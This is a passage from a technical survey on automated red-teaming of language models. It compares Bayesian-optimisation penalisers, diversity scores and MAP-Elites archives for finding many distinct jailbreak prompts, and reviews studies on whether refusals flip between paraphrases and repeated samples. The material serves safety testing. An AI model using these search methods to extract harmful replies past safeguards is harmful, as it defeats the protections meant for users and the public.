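The formula is a poor fit for red teaming because it can barely penalise a paraphrase of a probe whose predicted score is already at the maximum. Suppose the chosen probe's predicted score is 1, equal to M, and the other numbers are unchanged. The mean radius is then 0, so φ is 0.5 at the probe itself and 0.98 at a distance of 0.1. The paraphrase's acquisition value falls only from 0.95 to 0.93, so it enters the batch ahead of the different attack, which has a value of 0.60.

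A smaller standard deviation makes the problem worse. If it is 0.05 instead of 0.1, φ at a distance of 0.1 is above 0.9999. Using the best score so far as the estimate of M can also weaken the penalty. If that score is 0.5 and the chosen probe has a predicted score of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1, φ is 0.84 at the probe itself.

This makes sense for an engineer looking for a single maximum. A point that scores close to M may be right beside the best point, so the program should keep testing there. A red-teamer wants the program to move away from such points, because copies of a prompt that will almost certainly make the model fail are the least informative ones to add.

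The rule can repel too strongly around safe prompts. With M = 1 and L = 2, a probe with a predicted score of −0.8 has a mean exclusion radius of 0.9. But if any score above 0 counts as a failure, a failing prompt could be as close as 0.4. The highest-scoring prompt is not expected to lie in the exclusion zone, but lower-scoring failures might, and a red-teamer wants to find those too. Replacing M with the failure threshold would correct this for safe probes, but would make the penalty around predicted failures even weaker. These are deductions from the formula, not experimental results.

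### A harder penalty and local constants

Alvi, Ru and colleagues (2019), in *Asynchronous Batch Bayesian Optimisation with Improved Local Penalisation*, noticed that the original penaliser does not reach zero at the chosen point. Their method, PLAyBOOK, is for tests that finish at different times. Whenever one finishes, the program starts another, penalising the surroundings of those still running. This would suit a tester whose target model takes longer over some replies than others. One version uses a harder penaliser,

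φ = min(d/(r̄ + γσ/L), 1),

where r̄ is the mean radius and γ is a constant, which they set to 1. This φ is always 0 at the chosen point and rises in a straight line to 1. (In their experiments, they smoothed the corner where it reaches 1.) With the numbers from the example, the two penalisers compare as follows:

| Distance | Original, predicted score 0.6 | Original, predicted score 1 | Harder, predicted score 0.6 | Harder, predicted score 1 |
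|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00003 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | nearly 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.98 | nearly 1 | 1 | 1 |

The harder penaliser rules out an exact repeat, but it applies no penalty to a paraphrase at a distance of 0.1 from a near-certain failure.

PLAyBOOK's other change, which is more promising for red teaming, replaces the single L for the whole space with the steepest predicted slope in a small box around each chosen point. In a one-dimensional example, the global estimate was 3.47, while the local estimates were 0.712 in a flat area and 3.45 in a steep one. The global value made the zone in the flat area so small that the program went back there, whereas the local value led it to an unexplored peak.

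If many versions of an attack all score close to 1, the surface around them is nearly flat, and the local L might be 0.4 instead of 2. For a predicted score of 1, the harder penaliser would then be 0.4 at a distance of 0.1, enough to cut the paraphrase from 0.95 to 0.38 so that the different attack is chosen. This works only if the surrogate has learned that the area is flat. It predicts a peak at a single success surrounded by untested prompts, because the predicted score falls back to its starting value with distance.

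Alvi and colleagues' experiments do not show clearly which version is best. They used each version to tune nine settings of an image classifier, running four tests at once, then trained the classifier with the final settings. Its accuracy was 82.5 per cent with the original penaliser, 83.8 with the harder one, 84.2 with local constants and the original penaliser, and 83.0 with both changes. With 16 tests at once, the version with both changes did better than the original on a five-dimensional test function but worse on a simulated robot-pushing task, where results varied widely between runs.

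### A fixed minimum distance

A tester could also widen the zone by setting M above the top of the scale, though this is an indirect way of choosing a minimum distance by hand. With M = 1.4, for example, a predicted score of 1 again gives a mean radius of 0.2.

Maus, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Many Diverse Solutions with Bayesian Optimization*, let the user supply the distance, which can be any symmetric measure. Their method, ROBOT, searches for a ranked list of solutions. The first is the highest-scoring point, and each later one is the highest-scoring point at least τ away from every solution ranked above it. A red-teamer could use the distance between embeddings, or could define two probes as far apart only if they use different attack strategies.

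ROBOT builds on TuRBO, a method for searching many dimensions. TuRBO searches inside a trust region, a box around the best point it has found. The box doubles in width after a run of improvements and halves after a run of failures to improve. When it becomes too small, the search restarts elsewhere. ROBOT keeps one box for each solution that it wants, and repeats these steps:

1. The top-ranked box proposes a point by Thompson sampling.
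2. Each lower box proposes a point in turn, but only from candidates at least τ away from the proposals of all higher boxes.
3. The program tests the points and updates one surrogate that all the boxes share.
4. It centres the top box on the best point found so far, the next box on the best point at least τ away from that centre, and so on down the ranking.

Suppose τ is 0.2 and the program has found a probe scoring 1.0, a paraphrase at a distance of 0.1 from it scoring 0.98, and a different attack at a distance of 0.3 scoring 0.7. The first probe takes the top box, and the different attack takes the next one because the paraphrase is within τ of the first probe. A prompt that is almost certain to cause a failure now excludes its near-copies as strongly as any other prompt does, so the mismatch disappears.

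Maus and colleagues applied ROBOT to several problems with many dimensions. In one, it planned a Mars rover's route around obstacles, with each route described by 60 numbers. It found three distinct routes, and it found the best of them as quickly as TuRBO did when looking for only one. ROBOT also searched for sets of up to 100 molecules whose structural similarity to each other stayed below a limit. On one molecule task, asking for 50 molecules hardly slowed the search for the best one.

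Variety had a practical benefit in a lunar landing task. ROBOT found 20 control policies with different settings, and a majority vote among them landed safely on all 200 new terrains. A vote among policies from 20 separate TuRBO runs sometimes failed catastrophically, although those runs took 20 times as many tests as a single run. Finding 20 varied policies with ROBOT also took more tests than finding one, three times as many according to one part of the paper and about six times as many according to another.

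A version of ROBOT without the ranking, which discarded both proposals whenever two were too close, did worse on both tasks where the researchers tried it. Giving each box its own surrogate and data also made the results worse.

ROBOT's weak point for prompts is the choice of τ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to the same prompt can have a similarity above 0.8 even when their ideas differ. If the same is true of attacks, a similarity limit of 0.8 would wrongly treat many different attacks as copies, and a higher limit would let more copies through.

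### One search after another

Running many trust regions at once divides the budget among them. Perera, Neumann and Neumann (2025), in *Trust Region-Based Bayesian Optimisation to Discover Diverse Solutions*, tried a simpler method. It runs one TuRBO search, records the best solution, then starts another search that must stay at least τ away from every solution recorded so far. In a second version, the searches take turns and share their best solutions as they go.

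They compared both versions with ROBOT on 24 test functions, looking for ten solutions to each. With a minimum distance of 1.0, in a space 10 units wide in every dimension, both versions did significantly better than ROBOT on 22 of the functions in 10 and in 20 dimensions. ROBOT was better on one of the most rugged functions, whose good solutions naturally lie apart. A target model with many separate failure regions might resemble that function more than the smoother ones.

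At a minimum distance of 0.1, ROBOT also has a reported standard deviation of 0.00 over 30 runs, even on functions where the new methods' results varied by thousands. A randomised search should not produce identical averages, so the 30 runs were probably not independent. This makes the size of ROBOT's disadvantage doubtful.

The budget was 100 + 10D tests per solution in D dimensions, or 3,000 tests for ten solutions in 20 dimensions. If the same formula held for 768-dimensional embeddings, finding ten different attacks would take 77,800 queries, almost four times the 20,000 that Lee and colleagues allowed. Perera and colleagues did not test anything above 20 dimensions.

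### Weighing quality against variety

Quality-weighted Vendi scores avoid the need for a minimum distance. To choose a batch, Nguyen and Dieng start with the set of successes found so far and add candidates one at a time, each time taking the one that gives the highest value of

(average quality of the set) × (Vendi score of the set).

A known success has a quality of 1, and a candidate's quality is its estimated chance of success. The score compares each candidate with earlier successes and with the rest of the batch, so it penalises copies of a prompt even when that prompt is almost certain to succeed.

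The table gives the score after adding each candidate from the earlier example with the soup recipe, first when the tester knows of one failing probe, then when the tester knows of 20 identical copies of it.

| Candidate | Similarity to known failure | Chance of failure | Score, one known failure | Score, 20 known copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | – | – | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| Reworded copy | 0.9 | 50% | 0.91 | 1.026 |
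| Different attack | 0.3 | 30% | 1.24 | 1.155 |
| Request for a soup recipe | 0.05 | 1% | 1.01 | 1.153 |

With one known failure on the list, the different attack clearly scores highest. With 20 copies on the list, it scores only slightly higher than the soup recipe, because a candidate's own quality makes up only one twenty-first of the average. A tester using this score should therefore remove near-copies from the list first.

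Nguyen and Dieng tested the method on pools of candidates in which some items were valuable, much like a pool of prompts. In one pool, the targets were molecules that change their properties in light, which made up 36 per cent of the candidates. In another, the targets were alloys that can form a metallic glass, about 4 per cent of some 107,000 candidates. In a third, a collection of clothing images, the targets were T-shirts and tops. The effective number is the Vendi score of the successes.

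| Pool | Ignoring variety: successes, effective number | Weighing both: successes, effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Molecules | 167.5, 20.8 | 42.5, 34.7 |
| Alloys | 186.0, 26.4 | 153.7, 134.5 |
| Clothing | 155.0, 21.9 | 61.4, 48.8 |

The number of successes a tester loses by seeking variety depends heavily on the pool. For the alloys, the program lost 17 per cent of its successes and multiplied the effective number by five. For the molecules, it lost three quarters of its successes and raised the effective number by only two thirds. Random choice got an effective number of 30.6 on the molecules, more than the search that ignored variety.

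A setting called the order, q, adjusts the balance. The general Vendi score is

VS_q = (Σ λᵢ^q)^(1/(1 − q)),

where the λᵢ are the same eigenvalues as before. At q = 0 it simply counts different items, however similar they are, which gives the search that ignores variety. As q approaches 1, it becomes the usual Vendi score, and higher values discourage similar items more strongly. Raising q to 2 on the alloys reduced the successes to 137.6 and the usual effective number to 129.3, so more pressure for variety did not yield more of it by that measure.

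Nguyen and Dieng's method also matched ROBOT fairly closely on the rover and lunar landing tasks. They accept that ROBOT is the better choice when the user knows what minimum distance to require. But their method can choose from a fixed list using only a similarity measure, while ROBOT needs a continuous space for its boxes.

### What testers have tried on prompts

None of the experiments with local penalisation, PLAyBOOK, ROBOT, ROBOT's successor or quality-weighted Vendi scores searched for prompts. *Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models* (2023) did use a trust-region method, TuRBO, to search for prompts of four tokens, or pieces of words. With up to 768 numbers per token, the search had as many as 3,072 dimensions, far more than ordinary Bayesian optimisation can handle. But a single trust region concentrates the search around one attack, so it doesn't keep attacks apart.

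Lee and colleagues spread batches of real prompts with a determinantal point process. Its covariances depend on where the prompts lie, not on how severe their predicted failures are, so the penalty around a near-certain failure is no weaker than around another prompt with the same uncertainty. The program chooses only from the 200 highest-ranking prompts, which may be a weakness. In a pool of a million prompts, paraphrases of one attack could fill the whole list and leave no other attacks to choose from.

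A more basic difficulty for local penalisation is that a small change to a prompt can change its score sharply, which forces the exclusion radius to be small. Suppose that adding one sentence moves a prompt's embedding by 0.05 and raises its score from −0.9 to 0.5. Any valid L must then be at least 28. For a probe with a predicted score of 0.6 and M = 1, the mean exclusion radius would be at most about 0.014, too small to exclude most paraphrases.

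## Whether failures form smooth regions in prompt space

Every method that learns from earlier probes assumes that prompts close together tend to get similar scores. This can go wrong in three ways. Failures may not form regions of nearby prompts at all. They may form regions, but under a different distance measure from the embedding's. Or they may form regions under the embedding's distance, but a few thousand queries may be too few to find them in hundreds of dimensions. Evidence about one of these problems doesn't settle the others.

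### A map of failures over two traits

Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold of Failure*, argue that a model's failures form "attraction basins", extended areas where many different prompts lead to similar bad replies. They placed each prompt on a square map with two axes. The horizontal axis measured how indirect the request was, from a plain question (0) to an elaborate metaphor or hypothetical scene (1). The vertical axis measured how much authority the prompt claimed, from none (0) to that of an administrator or expert (1). GPT-5-Mini scored every prompt on both traits.

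A 25 × 25 grid divided the map into 625 cells. The search started from 100 prompts covering a range of harms and made 15,000 altered versions. It used MAP-Elites, an algorithm that keeps the best prompt found for each cell, in this case the most harmful one. Two judges, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored each reply from 0 to 1 in ten categories of harm, and the highest of the ten scores counted. Cells with a score above 0.5 belonged to a basin.

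| | Llama-3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells filled | 394 (63%) | 227 (36%) | 452 (72%) |
| Filled cells above 0.5 | 370 (94%) | 146 (64%) | 0 |
| Average score | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Highest score | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

For Llama-3-8B, an open model from 2024, nearly the whole explored area was one basin, crossed by narrow bands of lower scores at certain levels of authority. On the map of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, high scores clustered among direct requests that claimed little or moderate authority and along the top edge, with safe cells mixed in. Munshi and colleagues call this surface rough because small changes in the traits could switch the model's score between high and low. GPT-5-Mini had no basin at all. Even taken at face value, only one of the three maps has a broad, solid region of failure.

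### How scattered failures can look solid

Each cell shows only the worst prompt that the search found there. Llama's 394 filled cells received an average of about 38 of the 15,000 prompts each. If failures occurred at random and each prompt had a 7 per cent chance of causing one, the chance of at least one failure in 38 prompts would be 1 − 0.93^38, or 94 per cent, which is the share of Llama's cells above the threshold. GPT-OSS-20B's filled cells received about 66 prompts each, so a random failure rate of about 1.5 per cent would be enough to put 64 per cent of them above the threshold, as observed.

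The real search did not spread its prompts evenly, and Llama's true failure rate may have been much higher than 7 per cent. The calculation shows only that a solid region and a thin scatter of failures can produce the same map, so the basins may still be real. A better test would score several random prompts in each cell and check whether prompts from the same or neighbouring cells get more similar scores than prompts from distant cells.

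The result also depends on the search method. With the same number of queries to GPT-OSS-20B, the attack-rewriting program PAIR filled 395 cells, and only 73 of them (18 per cent) were above the threshold.

Llama's bands of lower scores may come from the model that scored the traits. Language models tend to give round scores, such as 0.35 or 0.40. On a grid with 25 rows, no multiple of 0.05 falls in the four rows that start at 0.16, 0.36, 0.56 and 0.76. The bands lie at about 0.35, 0.55 and 0.80, close to three of those rows. If few prompts landed there, the search had fewer chances to find a bad one, and the rows would look safer than they are. This explanation is a guess based on the published coordinates.

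GPT-5-Mini's ceiling of exactly 0.50 may have a similar explanation. Munshi and colleagues' settings appear to give the judges' yes-or-no votes and their probabilities half the weight each, so a reply that neither judge votes unsafe might be unable to score above 0.50. The paper attributes the ceiling to stronger alignment. The model would still be the safest of the three under the scoring explanation, but its flat map would not be evidence for or against smoothness.

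In a smaller run on five other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Large 3, 28 cells contained failures of all five. Each model failed in only 71 to 146 cells on average, so this much overlap would practically never happen if the models' failing cells were independent of one another. The models may share weak regions, or the search may have put most of its prompts in the same cells each time.

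Munshi and colleagues also estimate a Lipschitz constant of 6.75 for Llama. They use distances both on the map and between embeddings, and don't make clear which the constant refers to. If it refers to distance on the map, the score can go from 0 to 1 within 1/6.75, or 0.148, which is about four cells of width 0.04. It could fall from 1 to the threshold of 0.5 in less than two cells. A finite constant is not in itself evidence of smoothness, because any finite set of points at different positions has one, however much the scores jump.

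### Refusals that flip between paraphrases

A more direct test keeps the request fixed and changes only the wording. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, using 370 harmful requests and five models from 2024 and 2025. Each request had five versions: the original, a paraphrase made by translating it into another language and back, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question. Every model received the same texts at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness.

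Between 5 and 13 per cent of the requests, depending on the model, drew a safe reply in the original wording but a harmful one in at least one other wording. To check whether this was chance, the researchers sent the original wording five times to two of the models. DeepSeek-V3's replies differed in wording 98 per cent of the time, but the judge's verdict never changed for any of the 370 requests on either model. The changes in wording therefore caused the shift from safe to harmful replies on these two models.

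The same data also contain good evidence that neighbours fail together. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the published failure rates.

| Target model | Average failure rate per wording | Requests that failed in any wording | Same, if wordings failed independently | Chance that another wording of a failing request also fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.8% | 12.4% | 26% | at least 33% |
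| GPT-4o mini | 8.8% | 16.8% | 37% | at least 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.2% | 27.8% | 42% | at least 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.9% | 20.5% | 53% | at least 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.7% | 25.1% | 58% | at least 53% |

For GPT-4o, 100 requests in five wordings each produced about 29 failures. These came from only 12.4 requests, so a request that failed at all did so in 2.3 of its five wordings on average. If a tester picks one of the failures at random, the chance that another wording of the same request also fails is at least (2.3 − 1)/4, or about a third. This is a lower bound because requests with many failing wordings supply more of the failures. Across the five models, a paraphrase of a known failure is two to six times as likely to fail as an average prompt, but for three of them the lower bound is below half.

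Three of the four rewordings came from the same Chinese translation software, so they may resemble each other more than paraphrases usually do, but a translation into Chinese is not a small edit. No single rewording was the most dangerous for all models. The only statistically significant increase in failure rate came from the Chinese translation, for GPT-4o mini, so a tester can't count on any one kind of change to lead towards failures.

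Newer models also answer some wordings of a request safely and others unsafely. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on five wordings each of 115 ambiguous requests that could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose. On average, all five replies were safe for 53 per cent of the requests, all five were unsafe for 21 per cent, and the replies were mixed for 25 per cent. If each wording failed independently a third of the time, all five would fail for only 0.4 per cent of requests. The gap between 0.4 and 21 per cent is very large, though some of it comes from averaging weak models with strong ones.

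The mixed quarter is harder to interpret. Many of the models ran at their default temperature, and the study reports no repeated runs of the same wording, so some flips may be chance. The automatic grader was also least reliable on these ambiguous requests. Its harm ratings, on a scale from 0 to 3, were off by 0.78 points on average, compared with 0.17 for harmless requests.

Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, started from about 65 requests that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had refused, and wrote 25 variations of each that, for example, assigned the model a role or put the request in a hypothetical setting. GPT-4o did not fully refuse 4.4 per cent of the variations, and GPT-4.1 did not fully refuse 5.3 per cent. For 28 per cent of the original requests to GPT-4o, and 32 per cent of those to GPT-4.1, the model did not fully refuse at least one variation. If these replies had been spread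 at random across the requests, those shares would have been about 67 and 74 per cent.

The successes were concentrated in a minority of requests. Even for those requests, only about four of the 25 variations worked, so the model's failures were sparse there too. Some variations also asked for less than the original request, such as a high-level description, and answering them may be sensible.

### Random replies blur the boundary

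At temperatures above 0, a language model picks each token partly at random, so a prompt has a probability of failing instead of a fixed result. Testing each prompt only once can therefore make a smooth region look rough. For example, if five paraphrases each fail 30 per cent of the time and a tester sends each one once, the chance of getting a mixture of safe and unsafe replies is 1 − 0.7^5 − 0.3^5, or 83 per cent, even though all five have the same failure rate.

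Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured this effect by repeating prompts unchanged. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters replied to each of 876 harmful requests 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled each reply a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. Between 18 and 28 per cent of the requests received more than one label. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average fell from 25 to 11 per cent, which means that much of the instability involved partial answers.

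For Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply matched the majority of five replies 98.7 per cent of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3 per cent at temperature 1. At temperature 1, between 13 and 24 per cent of requests changed label within five replies, depending on the model. Uppaal and colleagues found only slightly more mixed results, 25 per cent, across five paraphrases. The models, requests and labels differ too much for a proper comparison, but a study of paraphrases needs repeated runs as a control because labels can change even when the wording doesn't.

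The instability was also concentrated in certain topics. For Llama, 89 per cent of requests for copyrighted text were unstable, compared with 22 per cent of requests about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. This looks like a wide, blurred boundary around copyright, where the model may not have learned a clear rule.

Inconsistent scoring by judges also makes failure regions look less smooth than they are. For nine of 154 requests, Larsen's judge did not give the same label to five identical replies that Qwen 2.5 7B produced at temperature 0. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) rephrased standard refusals and scored them with the safety classifier Llama Guard 3. Every phrasing had an average safety score of at least 0.95, but in the worst cases the score changed by more than 0.9 between two phrasings of a refusal. A search program would treat such a jump as a property of the target model.

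Repeating a promising probe separates chance from a real boundary, but it uses up queries. If a prompt fails 30 per cent of the time, an estimate of that rate from five replies has a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. A Gaussian process can instead treat the randomness as noise and average over neighbouring prompts, but this works only if those neighbours have similar failure probabilities.

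### Predicting failures that appear only on repetition

Broadwater and Broadwater tested this directly in September 2026 in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*. They sent 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a collection of safety tests, to two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B. They collected five replies to each prompt in one run and 150 in a separate run. A prompt that fails 2 per cent of the time has a 90 per cent chance of passing all five times in the short run and a 95 per cent chance of failing at least once in the long one.

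Qwen's overall rate of unsafe replies barely changed, from 7.50 to 7.54 per cent, but the number of prompts that failed at least once doubled from 771 to 1,554. Of the 4,923 prompts that had passed the short run, 790 (16 per cent) failed in the long one. For Gemma, the figure was 214 of 5,610 (3.8 per cent).

The researchers then tested whether a program could predict these hidden failures from the short run alone. They trained decision trees on embeddings and simple text features, such as length and punctuation. For each test prompt, they excluded prompts with the same intent from the training data, so the trees had to generalise from different requests. The table gives the rate of hidden failures in the top-ranked tenth, divided by the average rate.

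| Ranking method | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Longest prompts first | 0.82 | 1.64 |
| Linear model | 1.63 | 1.54 |
| Share of failures among the 20 nearest prompts | 2.31 | 1.82 |
| Decision trees | 2.54 | 1.87 |

In Qwen's top tenth, 41 per cent of the prompts had hidden failures. The plain neighbour count did nearly as well as the trees, which is good evidence that prompts close together in the embedding have similar failure probabilities. It also beat the linear model, which can only divide the space with one flat boundary. Several separate patches of failure would produce this result, although the linear model, with over 1,000 inputs, may also have fitted the training data too closely.

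The judge agreed with a human reviewer on only 80 per cent of 200 replies. With 150 replies per prompt, even a rare error by the judge can make a prompt appear to have a hidden failure when it has none, and the trees may have partly learned which prompts the judge gets wrong.

### Which distance predicts failure

The studies above define closeness between prompts differently. The map by Munshi and colleagues puts a request for malware and a request for insults in the same place if they are equally indirect and claim the same authority. A sentence embedding would put them far apart. It would also put a refused request close to a disguised version that the model complies with.

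In Heverin's tests, a prompt's success depended more on the content requested than on the kind of variation, which had only a small effect. Variations of requests for ransomware messages succeeded 16 per cent of the time with GPT-4o and 24 per cent with GPT-4.1, while variations of requests for malware code never did. These results favour measuring the distance between prompts by meaning, as does the earlier finding by Zymet and colleagues that their search learned faster with embeddings trained to capture meaning.

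But the best distance measure can depend on the target model. In Broadwater and Broadwater's study, simple text features and embeddings did about equally well for Qwen, with rates of 2.48 and 2.44 times the average. For Gemma, embeddings did better, with a rate of 1.73 times the average compared with 1.12 for text features.

*How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) studied wrongly refused prompts, using about 10,000 harmless prompts in groups of paraphrases. It compared each refused prompt with the five most similar accepted ones. Its "confusion" score combines differences in the model's token embeddings, its next-token probabilities and how predictable each text is to the model. Sentence similarity correlated only weakly with this score, which varied widely even among prompts with similarities above 0.9. The model can therefore process two prompts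 quite differently even when their sentence embeddings are nearly identical. However, the score doesn't measure how often the model refuses one prompt and accepts a similar one, so it is only indirect evidence about failure regions.

A tester can compare distance measures without sending more queries. For each prompt already scored, a program finds the nearest neighbours under each measure and checks how well their average score predicts the prompt's own. If no measure predicts scores better than the overall average does, the tester has little reason to use a surrogate. The program should leave out reworded copies of the same request, because otherwise almost any measure will look good.

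### A few thousand queries in hundreds of dimensions

Even with smooth regions and the right distance, the number of places to look grows very fast with the number of dimensions. Take the constant of 6.75 again, with a score between 0 and 1. Along each axis, the score can cross its whole range within 1/6.75, so a tester who assumes nothing else needs roughly one probe in every cube with sides of that length. The number of such cubes is 6.75^D:

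| Dimensions | Cubes |
|---|---|
| 2 | 46 |
| 5 | 14,000 |
| 10 | 200 million |

The mapping experiment's 15,000 queries would cover about five dimensions, while sentence embeddings often have 768. The estimate of five is optimistic, because a cube's opposite corners are farther apart than its sides are long.

Distances also become less informative. The cosine between two random 768-dimensional vectors averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√768, or 0.036. Nearly all pairs are therefore close to perpendicular, and each vector's nearest neighbour is hardly closer than its farthest, so a surrogate fitted to such points would have nothing to generalise from.

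Unlike random vectors, embeddings of real prompts occupy a small part of the space, and related prompts are clearly closer to each other than to the rest. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to the same prompt were far closer together than unrelated texts. The cube count is also a worst case, in which a score may change as fast as the constant allows in every direction. Zymet and colleagues searched 20 dimensions with only 10,000 rounds and more than doubled their success rate.

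### Longer length scales

Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024), in *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*, argue that the main obstacle is the complexity the surrogate assumes, not the number of dimensions. Their inputs lie in a unit cube, where the average squared distance between random points is D/6. If a Gaussian process keeps the same length scale ℓ as D grows, the similarity exp(−d²/(2ℓ²)) between typical points approaches zero. With a length scale of 0.5 in 24 dimensions, the Gaussian process treated even 5,000 points as practically unrelated.

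Their remedy is to make the length scale grow with √D, which cancels the growth in distance:

| Dimensions | Average squared distance | Similarity with ℓ = 0.5 | Similarity with ℓ growing as √D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 24 | 4 | 0.0003 | 0.14 |
| 768 | 128 | practically 0 | 0.14 |

This is a starting assumption, and the program can still shorten the scale along any dimension if that fits the data better. Hvarfner and colleagues tested the method on problems with up to 6,392 dimensions, the largest being control of a simulated humanoid. On all five of their high-dimensional tasks, the method ranked first or second among methods that included ones built for such problems.

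They also prove something that matters for red teaming. Suppose the surrogate sees all tested points as unrelated, and let ρ be the correlation between the best point so far and the next one that expected improvement picks. Then

ρ · √((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)) ≥ (f⁺ − m)/s,

where f⁺ is the best score, m the starting prediction and s its standard deviation. If the best score is one standard deviation above m, ρ is at least 0.54. At two standard deviations, it is at least 0.75. A surrogate that has learned nothing therefore doesn't explore at random, but stays close to its best success. For a red-teamer, that means more copies of an attack that already works.

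The √D rule doesn't carry over directly to prompts. Programs often scale embeddings to length 1, which puts unrelated ones about √2 apart regardless of dimension. The table's length scale for 768 dimensions, about 5.7, would then give even unrelated prompts a similarity of 0.97, and the surrogate would predict nearly the same score everywhere. With a length scale near 1, the similarity would be 0.37 for unrelated prompts and 0.82 for prompts whose embeddings have a cosine of 0.8.

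Later work disagrees about why simple methods do well. In *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi (2025) trace many failures of Bayesian optimization in high dimensions to the starting values of the length scales, which can leave almost no gradient for fitting them. They find that fitting the length scales by maximum likelihood is enough for state-of-the-art results, and that local search methods do better.

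*We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) takes smoothness to its extreme with a modified linear kernel. A plain linear kernel has a single flat boundary, so it could help find one good attack but would model several poorly. Hvarfner and colleagues measured success at finding a single maximum, which is generally weak evidence that a surrogate can locate many separate failure regions.

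### Smaller spaces and kernels for text

Other methods search a smaller space. Trust-region methods such as TuRBO need the surrogate to be accurate only inside a small box, though the box has as many dimensions as the full space. Subspace methods assume that only a few directions affect the score and search only along those. This assumption is plausible for prompts but unproven, and the directions that matter for one kind of attack may not matter for another.

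A program can also learn a smaller space by compressing embeddings, as Zymet and colleagues did, or by training a neural network to turn texts into short vectors and back. Compression may discard the detail that separates a refused prompt from a successful one. A network trained partly to predict the judge's scores is more likely to keep that detail, but training it requires scored prompts, and it may keep only what distinguishes the attacks found so far.

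String kernels measure the similarity of two texts by the sequences of characters or words they share, without using embeddings. In the earlier example of the flat tyre and the flat note, a string kernel based on word pairs would carry a result over from the tyre to the flute but not to the paraphrase about the puncture. This is a serious weakness when a prompt's topic causes the failure, but it could be an advantage when the cause is a fixed template or an odd arrangement of symbols. Yoon and colleagues' compression distance, which also responds to repeated sequences, worked best on tasks of that kind. Because the sum of two kernels is also a valid kernel, a tester can combine a string kernel with an embedding-based one and fit their weights to the scores.

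### When a rough surface is good enough

A surrogate can be useful without predicting scores accurately, because its predictions only have to rank prompts by how likely they are to fail, as Broadwater and Broadwater point out. Suppose 4 per cent of a pool fails, and the surrogate's predictions have a correlation of 0.3 with the true scores, so that they explain 9 per cent of the variance. If predictions and scores are both normally distributed, about 10 per cent of the top-ranked tenth will fail, 2.5 times the average. The surrogate can therefore help even if the other 91 per cent of the variance is jagged across prompt space.

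Methods that rely on exact distances, such as local penalisation, are less robust. A Gaussian process that assumes a smooth surface where there is none also greatly underestimates its uncertainty.

A tester can correct the uncertainties by splitting the starting variance into a smooth part shared by neighbouring prompts and a part specific to each prompt. In the earlier example, every prompt started with a 16 per cent chance of failing, and probe P then failed with a score of 0.5. For a paraphrase with a similarity of 0.95 to P, a fully smooth model predicts a 99.8 per cent chance of failure, while a model in which half the variance is specific to each prompt predicts 48 per cent. Zhou and colleagues' results, where the guaranteed chance for another wording ranged from 20 to 59 per cent, fit the second model much better.

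A ranking that is good on average isn't enough for coverage. Three quarters of Qwen's hidden failures lay outside the top-ranked tenth. A surrogate that has learned from one kind of attack may rank a different kind below harmless prompts, and a tester who follows the ranking will then reach those attacks later than by choosing at random. Setting aside part of each batch for random prompts limits this risk, but it works slowly. With ten random prompts per batch, a failure region that makes up 1 per cent of the pool gets its first random probe after about ten batches on average.

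## Keeping an archive of different attacks

A surrogate's ranking can neglect unfamiliar kinds of attack. An archive reduces this risk by comparing each attack only with others of its kind. Researchers call this quality-diversity search, because it looks for the best solution of each kind instead of one best solution overall. *Quality Diversity* (Pugh, Soros and Stanley, 2016) takes the idea from natural evolution, which improves species within their niches while also producing new ones.

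### How MAP-Elites fills a grid

Most red-teaming archives adapt MAP-Elites, an algorithm from *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015). The tester first chooses descriptors, the features in which the solutions should differ, such as an attack's topic and style. Dividing each descriptor into categories or intervals gives a grid, with one cell for every combination. The tester puts some starting prompts into their cells, and the program then repeats these steps:

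1. Pick a prompt from the archive at random, as the parent.
2. Mutate it, which means making a changed copy, the child.
3. Send the child to the target model, score the reply and find the child's cell.
4. If the cell is empty, put the child in it. Otherwise, replace the occupant only if the child scores higher.

Suppose a small archive has two topics, fraud and insults, and two styles, role play and misspellings. Scores run from 0 to 1.

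| Insertion | Child's cell | Score | Result | Coverage | QD-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fraud, role play | 0.6 | Enters an empty cell | 25% | 0.6 |
| 2 | Insults, misspellings | 0.3 | Enters an empty cell | 50% | 0.9 |
| 3 | Fraud, role play | 0.5 | Discarded, since 0.5 is below 0.6 | 50% | 0.9 |
| 4 | Fraud, role play | 0.8 | Replaces the occupant | 50% | 1.1 |

The second prompt stays because no other prompt falls in its cell, even though it scores lower than the discarded third one. It might even be the parent of the fourth. A search for the single best attack would probably have dropped the second prompt.

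The last two columns are the usual measures of an archive:

coverage = filled cells / all cells

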